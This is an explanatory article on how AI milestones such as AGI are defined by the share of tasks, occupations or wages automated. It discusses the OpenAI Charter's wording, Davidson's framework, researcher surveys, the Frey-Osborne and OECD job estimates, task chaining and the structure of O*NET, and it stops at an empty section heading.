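# Defining AI Milestones by the Share of Tasks or Wages Automated

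## What it means to define an AI milestone by a share of work

Forecasters, economists and AI companies often describe advanced AI by the share of human work that it could do. They may state the share loosely, as "most" work, or as a figure such as 20%, 90% or 100%. Such milestones appear in company definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's), in surveys of AI researchers and in models of economic growth. Measuring the share requires first deciding which tasks to count, how heavily to weight each, and what AI must do with a task before it counts as automated.

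The best-known example is in the Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording goes back to April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it from the new charter. "Most" suggests more than half, but OpenAI does not say whether that means half the kinds of work people do, half the hours, or half the pay. It also does not say whether the systems have to beat an average worker or a good one.

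Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was much more exact. He asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes the thinking parts of a plumber's job as well as office work. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their workflows to the AI and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The 20% is not based on a list of tasks. Davidson concedes that the share would be hard to measure, that the economy keeps gaining new tasks, and that the cost at which AI does the work remains an open question.

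In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems, taken together, could feasibly do 90% of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this within 25 years. The researchers defined human tasks as every unique task that people currently do for pay. They distinguished tasks from jobs, since AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. They didn't weight the tasks, so the definition, read literally, counts driving a lorry and tuning a harpsichord equally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in a review of automation forecasts that the survey defined neither "automatable" nor the percentages, and that respondents' guesses for the share automatable in ten years ranged from 10% to 100%. Part of that range must reflect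 disagreement about AI, but it is unclear how much, because two respondents who expected the same AI capabilities could have calculated the share from different totals.

### The general form

All three milestones fit one formula. Take a list of tasks, give each a weight, check each against a test, and divide the weight of the tasks that pass by the weight of the whole list:

$$\text{automation share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

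Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the task passes the test and 0 if it does not.

The share of work that a given AI can automate depends on how the share is defined. Suppose a clinic pays $1,000 a week for writing up notes, $500 for booking appointments, $2,500 for reading scans and $1,000 for changing dressings, and AI can do the notes and the bookings. Weighted by pay, the automation share is 1,500 ÷ 5,000, or 30%. If each task counts equally, the share is 50%. If dressings are excluded because they are manual work, the pay-weighted share is 37.5%. If dressings are included, but a nurse has to check every note and the test allows no human help, only the bookings count and the pay-weighted share is 10%.

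Anyone who states a milestone of this kind makes seven choices, on purpose or by default. The unit may be a task or a whole occupation. The task list sets the denominator. The test determines when a task counts as automated, and the weights determine how much it counts. The base year determines which year's economy the tasks and wages come from. The sixth choice is the percentage itself, and the seventh is whether the share measures capability (what AI could do if people put it to work) or deployment (what people actually use it for).

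| Choice | OpenAI | Davidson | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Work" | Tasks | Tasks |
| Task list | Economically valuable work, no list | Cognitive tasks in the world economy, no list | Every unique task people do for pay, no list |
| Test | Outperforms humans, highly autonomous | Does the task as well as a professional; adaptation is profitable and takes a year at most | Feasible at or above the level of a typical human |
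| Weights | Not stated | Economic value | Not stated |
| Base year | Not stated | 2020 | The survey year, 2018 |
| Percentage | "Most" | 20% and 100% | 90%, also 50% and 99% |
| Capability or deployment | Apparently capability | Capability, with enough computing power to run the AI at scale | Capability |

Small changes in wording can change several parts of a definition at once, such as which work counts, how well AI must do it, and what share of it AI must do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Google's, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and with a Microsoft description of AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Google's definition covers only cognitive work and requires AI to equal humans, while OpenAI's requires AI to outperform them. Microsoft's version raises the required share to 100%. The same paper reports a milestone from Ben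 Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who would call AI transformative once it passes a test of employability for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Unlike the other definitions, Mann's specifies how to weight the work, but it counts jobs instead of tasks.

Economists fill in the formula in their own way. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) the automatable share is

$$m_A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}[c_A(i) < w]\,di$$

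which lines up all tasks between 0 and 1, gives them equal weight, and counts a task whenever the cost of having an AI agent do it, $c_A(i)$, is below the wage $w$. This is a definite test, and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The wage sits inside it, so a general rise in wages would push the share up even if no AI system had changed.

A cost test of this kind still only describes what employers would have reason to do. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) separates the share of tasks that AI can in principle perform from the share it has actually taken over, which also depends on cost, profitability and the friction of adoption. In that model the actual share climbs gradually towards the technical one, so the two can be far apart for a while. A forecaster who says "50% automated" without specifying which share could therefore be off by years.

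Arguments over whether AGI has arrived are hard to settle when the definition doesn't fix the share of work required or how to weight it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the Australian outlet Information Age. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials included no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) paraphrased the company's old definition as "all" economically valuable work, a far higher bar than "most". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, which is an objection to the weights in the formula.

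The Charter definition had already caused a dispute over an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, after the writer Dean Ball suggested that the model met OpenAI's standard. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, pointing to useful cognitive work that the model could not do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra was also discussing Wikipedia's definition, which refers to "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and such examples are strong evidence against a claim that broad. They are weak evidence against a claim about "most", because a system could fail at a great many things and still do more than half. Cotra acknowledges that people read such phrases "in massively different ways".

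Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, thinks more evidence about the models would not settle whether current systems count as AGI. He tested several families of AGI definition against the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under performance-based definitions, but it could not be judged under economic ones without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. OpenAI seems in no hurry to tighten its wording. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission in April without defining AGI, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggers anything in a contract.

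### Terms from economics

Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. An occupation is a named kind of job, which economists treat as a bundle of tasks. The distinction matters because technology usually changes the tasks in a job before it eliminates the job. Epoch AI gives the examples of secretaries and software engineers, who still exist as occupations but do very different work from their predecessors.

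The wage bill is the total pay of all workers in an economy, a sector or an occupation. One common way to weight a task is by its part of the wage bill. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as machines and buildings. People easily confuse a share of wages with a share of the economy. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and the labour share at about half. AI that automated 20% of that labour would therefore do work worth about $10 trillion a year, or 10% of world output.

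The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. For example, suppose every operation at a hospital requires both anaesthesia and surgery, and the staff can manage ten operations a day. If a machine then quadruples the supply of anaesthesia, the hospital still performs ten operations a day. The elasticity between the two tasks is zero because extra anaesthesia can't replace surgery.

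Output rises more when the tasks can replace each other more easily. With an elasticity of substitution of one, and with both tasks equally important in production, the same fourfold increase would double output, since the square root of four is two. If the tasks could replace each other perfectly and began in equal amounts, output would rise two and a half times. An automation share is therefore not enough to predict how much richer an economy will become, because that also depends on how much production relies on the tasks that people still do.

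### Why forecasters use fractions

Despite these difficulties, a fraction can show gradual progress in the years before a milestone is reached. A Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, gives only a pass or a fail. A fraction also covers the whole economy, while a benchmark in programming or medicine covers a small part of it.

Davidson considered using economic growth instead, for example the time it takes annual growth to go from 5% to 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could hold output back even if AI became vastly more capable, so the forecast would be about the bottlenecks as much as the AI. The share of tasks, he writes, "dovetails nicely with economic models of automation". In those models, people or machines perform each of the many tasks that produce the economy's output, and the share that machines perform is already a variable. A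 forecaster can therefore enter a guess about AI and get a guess about output or research progress.

### Where the idea comes from

In artificial intelligence, the idea goes back at least to Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. In a 2005 article, he argued that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated" (abstract reprinted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). He proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress (passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). His sample jobs, taken from an American employment listing, included roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, and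 marriage and family counsellor.

Nilsson's test already has many of the problems found in later definitions. His paper's abstract refers to tasks, but the test counts jobs, and a plain fraction of job titles gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he later revised the test to count jobs that people have the capability to automate, whether or not they have done so, partly because he expected many of today's jobs to disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested a more concrete test, with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this would be a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

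Economists began studying tasks for a different reason. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates. They took a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks and asking which ones a computer could perform. They credit Herbert Simon with the earliest treatment of this question that they knew of, in 1960. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, and their model assumes that computers substitute perfectly for workers in routine tasks. They did not estimate the elasticity of substitution between routine and nonroutine tasks, but set it at one to keep the algebra tractable.

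Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks. Computers now do both, which shows how quickly a test for automation can become outdated, but analysing work by task has held up better than those examples. Using US data on job content from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that people in rapidly computerising industries came to spend less of their work on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and dealing with others. In their model, changes in tasks accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

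## Counting tasks or counting whole occupations

An automation share can count tasks or whole occupations. A task counts once AI passes the test for it, while an occupation counts only when AI passes the tests for every task in it. AI can therefore pass the tests for a large share of tasks and still score zero on the share of occupations.

Suppose an economy has ten occupations of equal size, each with ten equal tasks. If AI can do five tasks in every occupation, it has automated 50% of tasks and no whole occupations. If it can do every task in five occupations and none in the rest, it has automated 50% of tasks and 50% of occupations. Counting tasks gives the same figure in both cases, although AI could fully replace workers only where it can do everything they do.

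AI could do most tasks without fully automating any occupation. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has roughly 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations, or about 21 tasks per occupation, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). An occupation counts as fully automated only if AI can do all of its tasks, so AI could do about 95% of the listed tasks and the count of automated occupations would still be zero if the other 5% included one task from each occupation.

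Even if the tasks AI can't do were spread randomly across occupations, the occupation count would lag far behind the task count. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others. The chance that it can do all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 99% per task, the chance rises to 82%. A small late gain in the share of tasks could therefore produce a much larger gain in the share of occupations.

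Machines have rarely taken over a whole occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen followed the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010. He found only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell or because a new technology made the service obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators. But this finding depends heavily on counting whole occupations. An occupation that lost nine in ten of its workers to machines would still count as surviving, and so would one whose members now do quite different work under the old title. The finding is also based on machines that each did a few things, so it is weaker evidence about AI that can do many.

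### Why one estimate was half of jobs and another was 9%

The best-known dispute over whether to count tasks or whole occupations began in 2013, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how many American jobs machines could take over. As Epoch AI describes their method, they asked AI researchers whether machines would soon be technically able to take over each of 70 occupations completely. They then fitted a statistical model relating the answers to nine O*NET ratings of skills that were hard for machines, covering perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The model scored all the other occupations. Those that scored above 70%, which Frey and Osborne called high risk, accounted for about half of US employment.

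Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's own scores and combined them with a survey in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. They compared jobs with different mixes of tasks to estimate how much each task raised or lowered the score, then used those estimates to score jobs by their tasks.

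Most of the gap comes from this last step. Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper the same score because they had judged bookkeeping as a whole. With task data, a bookkeeper who also trains colleagues and calms angry clients can get a lower score than one who only enters figures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also criticizes ratings for whole occupations because they can miss how much tasks vary within them. The 70% cut-off then magnifies the difference. If the training and client work lower a job's score by only ten points, from 75% to 65%, the job drops out of the high-risk group.

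The 9% is the share of jobs at high risk, though people sometimes quote it as the share of tasks that machines could do. Machines could do a good part of almost every job even if few jobs are at high risk. Reusing Frey and Osborne's scores does not seem to explain the low figure, since Epoch AI reports that Duckworth and colleagues (2019) collected new task ratings from 156 experts and also found few occupations that machines could take over entirely. All these numbers rest on what experts thought machines could do in the 2010s, so they are not a guide to AI in 2026.

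### What AI researchers forecast for tasks and for occupations

Surveys of AI researchers show an even stranger gap. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

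The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so these dates are not medians of the answers. The gap between the two dates had also appeared in both earlier rounds, starting with the survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

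| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference between counting tasks and counting occupations can't explain this result. The two counts differ at 50% or 90%, but they should agree at 100%, because an AI that can do every task can do every occupation made of those tasks. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know its cause. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who forecast occupations had also just estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among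 the last automated.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two further reasons. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

Much of the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations seems likely to arise because a question about occupations makes respondents think of the hardest job first, while "every task" is abstract and doesn't bring a particular job to mind. In the 2022 round, according to Epoch AI, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do all the tasks of truck drivers and retail salespeople within 10 years, but put the last occupations 80 years away. Wording has large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could do every task by given years implied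 a 50% chance in 34 years, while those asked for the years when given probabilities would be reached implied a 50% chance in 17. But nobody has separately tested the possible causes of the gap between tasks and occupations.

One way to handle the gap is to pool the answers to both questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the answers differ only because of the wording, but if respondents had different events in mind, the pooled range doesn't describe either event.

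The 2023 dates are also becoming outdated. AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, has since released a 2024 round titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so researchers probably now expect earlier dates.

A more recent panel used a definition that counts both tasks and occupations. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the threshold applies to each occupation, a system that does all of an accountant's work and none of a translator's would not qualify, whereas an average of 90% across the economy would allow it. But people could still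 be needed for up to a tenth of these tasks in each occupation, so AI could meet the definition without fully automating any of them. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050.

Other surveys ask people what share of their own job AI could do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that most Anthropic staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. That is a natural inference, but whether it holds depends on what happens to the remaining 20% of the work.

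### Whether a job is the sum of its tasks

Adding up the tasks in a job assumes that whether AI takes over a task depends only on that task. Demirer and colleagues argue that it also depends on the tasks before and after it. They describe work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts only the report, the data scientist has to check the report. If AI also fetches the data and builds the analysis, the data scientist still checks only the report. They call such a run of adjacent steps a chain.

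The saving comes at a price, because a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If a chain runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$, and each attempt takes the worker time $t_r$ to prompt and check, the expected time is

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

where each $q$ is the chance that AI gets that step right. The worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

Demirer and colleagues give an example of a job with three steps, which take a person an illustrative 25, 6 and 8 minutes. AI gets them right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Considered separately, the first two steps should stay with the person. Checking the first takes as long as doing it, and checking AI's attempts at the second until one succeeded would take nearly 12 minutes instead of 6. With AI doing only the last step, the job takes 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and the worker spends 4 minutes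 checking each final result, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI therefore does the middle step even though it usually gets it wrong, because giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps.

The order of the steps can matter as much as how many of them suit AI. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI, but if the two steps that suit AI are next to each other, AI does both, which is half the job. The task list is identical in both cases, so an automation share calculated from the list alone would not reflect the difference.

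Chaining can also make automation happen in jumps. With the numbers in that example, AI takes over both adjacent steps at once when its reliability on each passes about 61%. If the steps are not adjacent, it takes over neither until its reliability reaches 75%.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which O*NET tasks AI could speed up with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. They had a language model work out a plausible order for the tasks, because O*NET doesn't list them in the order people do them. The tasks people gave to AI did cluster more than they would by chance. After controls for the type of work, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it did the one immediately before or after. But the average run of consecutive AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, so more than half of the runs were a single task.

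The evidence that scattered tasks hold AI back is more mixed. Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect across O*NET occupations, but they did find one in a catalogue of business processes such as procurement, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. These results are correlations, and the catalogue covers a narrower range of work. Chaining is a good reason to doubt that tasks are independent, but so far it seems to have a modest effect on how people use AI.

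A second problem with simple addition is that the rest of the job changes once AI takes over part of it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, assume that workers spread the time they save across their other tasks, in proportion to the time each already takes. Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week on records, 30% on customers and 20% on coordination. If AI took over the records, the clerk would spend 60% on customers and 40% on coordination, and the job would suit a different person. In their model, clerks who were best at records tend to leave and lose pay, while those good with customers gain. They sorted O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and estimated that only 2% of occupations spend more than half of working time on one category, so AI that masters a single kind of work will usually leave most of a job in place.

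Whether employers then need fewer people depends on demand. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can put more care into strategy. If AI halves the time each case takes and clients want no more legal work than before, firms need half as many lawyers, but if the lower price doubles the number of cases, they need as many as before. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping may be left with work that demands more expertise, in which case wages could rise while employment falls. The share of tasks automated can be the same in all these examples.

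Adding up the hours spent on tasks AI can do is a reasonable way to measure how much of a job it can do, and Gans agrees that tasks are the right place to start. But that total is a poor predictor of how many people will keep the job or what they will do in it.

Counting occupations has the same problem, because employers decide where one occupation ends and another begins. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians. As long as one person does both, AI that can only read images automates no occupation. If the hospital had made image reading a separate job, the same AI would automate a whole occupation.

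## Where the list of tasks comes from

Much of the research on automation shares takes its list of tasks from the O*NET database, which has titles and descriptions for 1,016 occupations. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* gives task statements for only 923 of them. A task statement briefly describes something people do in the job, such as "Keep records of work assignments" for plumbers. Each statement belongs to only one occupation, so if plumbers and electricians both keep records, the list has a separate entry for each.

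Analysts draft new task statements from workers' comments, research into new technologies and information from professional associations, according to O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*. People who do the job, or experts on it, then say in a survey whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a five-point scale, and how often they do it, in seven bands from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the survey doesn't define importance. One plumber might rate a task by how much of the week it takes and another by how much damage a mistake would do.

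A task is core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. All other rated tasks are supplemental.

The survey team renews the task ratings in batches, so any one edition mixes ratings from different years. O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations, but O*NET's *What's New?* reports new ratings for only 205 in August 2026 and none in the three releases before that. The number of tasks also changes. O*NET's *Task Statements* had 19,281 entries in O*NET 28.3, 18,796 in O*NET 30.1 (December 2025) and 18,838 in August 2026.

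### What the list looks like for plumbers

O*NET's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists 30 tasks, 24 of them core, and gives each an importance score out of 100. These are 12 of them, with the wording shortened:

| Importance | Label | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Core | Shut off water, steam or gas to a section of pipe |
| 80 | Core | Install underground water and sewage pipes |
| 77 | Core | Plan the layout, installation or repair of a pipe system |
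| 76 | Core | Review blueprints, building codes or specifications |
| 75 | Core | Direct helpers |
| 68 | Core | Estimate time, material or labour costs |
| 68 | Core | Keep records of work assignments |
| 66 | Core | Replace washers, mend broken pipes, open clogged drains |
| 64 | Supplemental | Inspect sites for obstructions or holes |
| 58 | Supplemental | Install fixtures that save water or energy |
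| 52 | Core | Install green plumbing equipment, such as flow restrictors |
| 47 | Supplemental | Pump out flooded manholes and basements |

The tasks on the list vary greatly in size. Shutting a valve and installing an underground water system each count as one task, and plumbers rate them equally important. The entry for fixing washers, broken pipes and clogged drains could cover most of a household plumber's week. Two entries about water-saving equipment overlap so much that AI could hardly do one without the other.

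The share also depends on whether we count all tasks or only those labeled core. Suppose AI could do the six plumbing tasks that are mostly planning or paperwork: drawing pipe systems, planning them, reviewing blueprints, selecting pipe sizes, estimating costs and keeping records. Those six are 20% of the full list but 25% of the core tasks.

### Tasks, activities and abilities

Tasks are the most detailed level in O*NET. O*NET groups them under broader work activities, which many occupations share. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* arranges these activities in three layers. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to one of 41 general activities, such as "Getting Information". O*NET also rates the abilities a job requires, such as manual dexterity, but these mainly describe the worker.

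Researchers have built estimates at all these levels. According to Epoch AI, Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated activities, and Felten and colleagues linked AI benchmarks to abilities. Broader units require fewer ratings, but it is harder to judge whether AI can do them. For example, Eloundou and colleagues noticed that the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cage worker handling cash and an online merchant confirming orders by email. AI that can confirm the orders may be no use for handling the cash.

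### How splitting a task changes the share

No standard sets how much work one task statement covers, so an unweighted share depends partly on how the analysts divided up the work. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and AI can do four of them, for a share of 40%. If an analyst splits one of those four into five smaller tasks, the share rises to eight out of 14, or 57%, even though the work and the AI haven't changed. If the analyst instead splits a task that AI can't do into five, the share falls to four out of 14, or 29%.

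In general, if AI can do $k$ of $n$ tasks and someone splits one task into $m$ parts, the new share is

$$\frac{k+m-1}{n+m-1} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{k}{n+m-1}$$

depending on whether AI can do all the parts or none of them.

Weighting the tasks solves this problem only if the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the original task. If the original task took five hours a week and each of its five parts takes one, a share weighted by hours doesn't change. Importance scores don't add up this way. Workers might well rate each part as important as the original task, and the same work would then count five times as much.

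A task that AI can do only in part is a harder case. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) gives the example "diagnose and repair heating systems". Diagnosis takes judgement but could be done on a computer, while repair is physical work in an unpredictable space. Suppose a technician spends ten hours a week on this, three of them on diagnosis, and AI can do only the diagnosis. If the work is listed as one task, it fails the test and contributes nothing, but if it is listed as two, it contributes three hours. Weighting by time doesn't remove this difference, because splitting the task lets diagnosis pass the test on its own.

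Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split such tasks using O*NET's links between tasks and detailed work activities, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. For instance, a chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems became three units: gathering the patient's history, examining the patient and making the diagnosis. The method is sensible and other researchers can repeat it, but it can split a task only where O*NET links that task to more than one activity. Two of the three chiropractor units still received identical ratings for mental difficulty, physical difficulty and regulation.

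Other researchers use language models to split tasks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) has a model divide each task into subtasks and estimate what percentage of the time each one takes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also divides each task into two to five subtasks, but gives the whole task one label based on the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. With diagnosis taking three of the ten hours, the first method would let 30% of the heating task count as work AI can do, while the second would label the whole task as work AI can't do. If diagnosis took six hours, the share under the first method would be 60%, and the second would label the whole task as work AI can do.

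Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* avoids partial cases by defining tasks as the "lowest level subtasks", so that AI can either do one or not. This works in a model, but it is unclear where the lowest level is. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) breaks 1,961 work activities into 15,817 elementary steps, about eight per activity, and notes that researchers a century ago divided jobs into single motions of the body.

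### What the list leaves out

O*NET's task statements are examples of what people do in an occupation, not a complete list. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) makes this point in its instructions for comparing editions of O*NET. A task that disappears from the list may have become part of a broader entry or been split into several narrower ones, so its absence is not evidence that a machine took it over. O*NET also merges whole occupations. It once had a separate code for pipe fitters and steamfitters but now includes them in the entry for plumbers.

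Much of the missing work seems to involve dealing with other people. Only one of the plumbers' 30 tasks, directing helpers, is mainly about dealing with people, and none mentions customers. Yet when plumbers rated general activities, they gave communicating with colleagues and supervisors 70 out of 100, scheduling 66, and resolving conflicts and negotiating 46. In the same survey, 79% said they had face-to-face discussions every day. Even if AI and robots could pass a test for every listed task, a person might still have to agree with the electrician on who works in the crawl space first. The ratings don't measure how many hours such coordination takes, so the omission could be small or large.

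Unpaid work is also missing. O*NET's 2018 federal filing, *Supporting Statement Part B*, defines the people it samples as employees working in the United States, which leaves out parents, volunteers and people doing their own home repairs. This can matter even for paid work, because AI can move tasks between paid and unpaid work. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* has two authors, one of whom used photographs and Anthropic's Claude to diagnose and repair household plumbing problems without calling a plumber. A plumber lost paid work, but a person still did the physical repairs without pay, and an automation share has no obvious way to count this.

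New work reaches the list slowly. O*NET has 338 new or revised tasks waiting for a future survey, and an earlier release identified drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. A plan to add remote work and digital collaboration to the survey's questions on working conditions came out only in September 2026. Tasks that don't exist yet are a separate and bigger problem for long-range forecasts.

One list also covers everyone in an occupation. Drain technicians, pipe welders and sprinkler fitters are all classed as plumbers, and their survey answers vary widely. Asked how important it was to coordinate or lead others, 36% said extremely important and 13% said not important at all. About 43% said they were on ladders, scaffolds or poles almost continually, while 29% said they climbed them less than half the time. The 2018 filing says the estimates are meant to distinguish occupations and may not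 capture subtle differences between jobs in different industries. AI that can do half the tasks on the plumbers' list might therefore do most of one plumber's work and very little of another's.

### Using an American list for the whole world

Milestones such as Davidson's refer to the world economy, but O*NET describes American jobs. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to correct for this by having a language model judge 18,797 O*NET tasks separately in 124 economies, or about 2.3 million task-country pairs. They count a task as exposed in a country if existing technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could feasibly take over or reorganise a non-trivial share of the task's labour there.

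The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the pairs were exposed by the American standard but not by the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The model's reasons suggest that automation is more feasible where firms have machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where work depends on local knowledge and trusted relationships.

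Some evidence suggests that these ratings reflect real differences. Garg and colleagues tested them on 12 countries, leaving each one out when fitting the model. In 11 of the 12, the ratings predicted how sophisticated firms' technology was better than fixed industry scores did. The ratings were also modestly associated with how much people in 95 countries used Claude for general work activities (about 0.19 on a standardised scale), but the association was close to zero for individual tasks (about 0.02). The Atlas is therefore more convincing about broad kinds of work than about any particular task.

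The Atlas changes the test for each country but always uses the American task list, O*NET. The list may omit work that is common in South Sudan but rare in the United States, and it includes many tasks that hardly anyone in South Sudan does, which still count towards that country's total. The 61.6% for China is a share of O*NET's entries, and the share of Chinese workers' time could be very different.

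### Lists from job adverts

Job adverts could supply a more current list, since they would probably pick up new kinds of work sooner than a survey that takes years to complete. O*NET already uses them for job titles and software. Its February 2026 release used adverts to update the titles for 635 occupations, about three times as many as received new task ratings in August. But adverts describe what employers want from new staff, which may not be what existing staff do. A list built from them would also lean towards occupations that are growing or have high turnover, because those produce more adverts.

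### Where cognitive work ends

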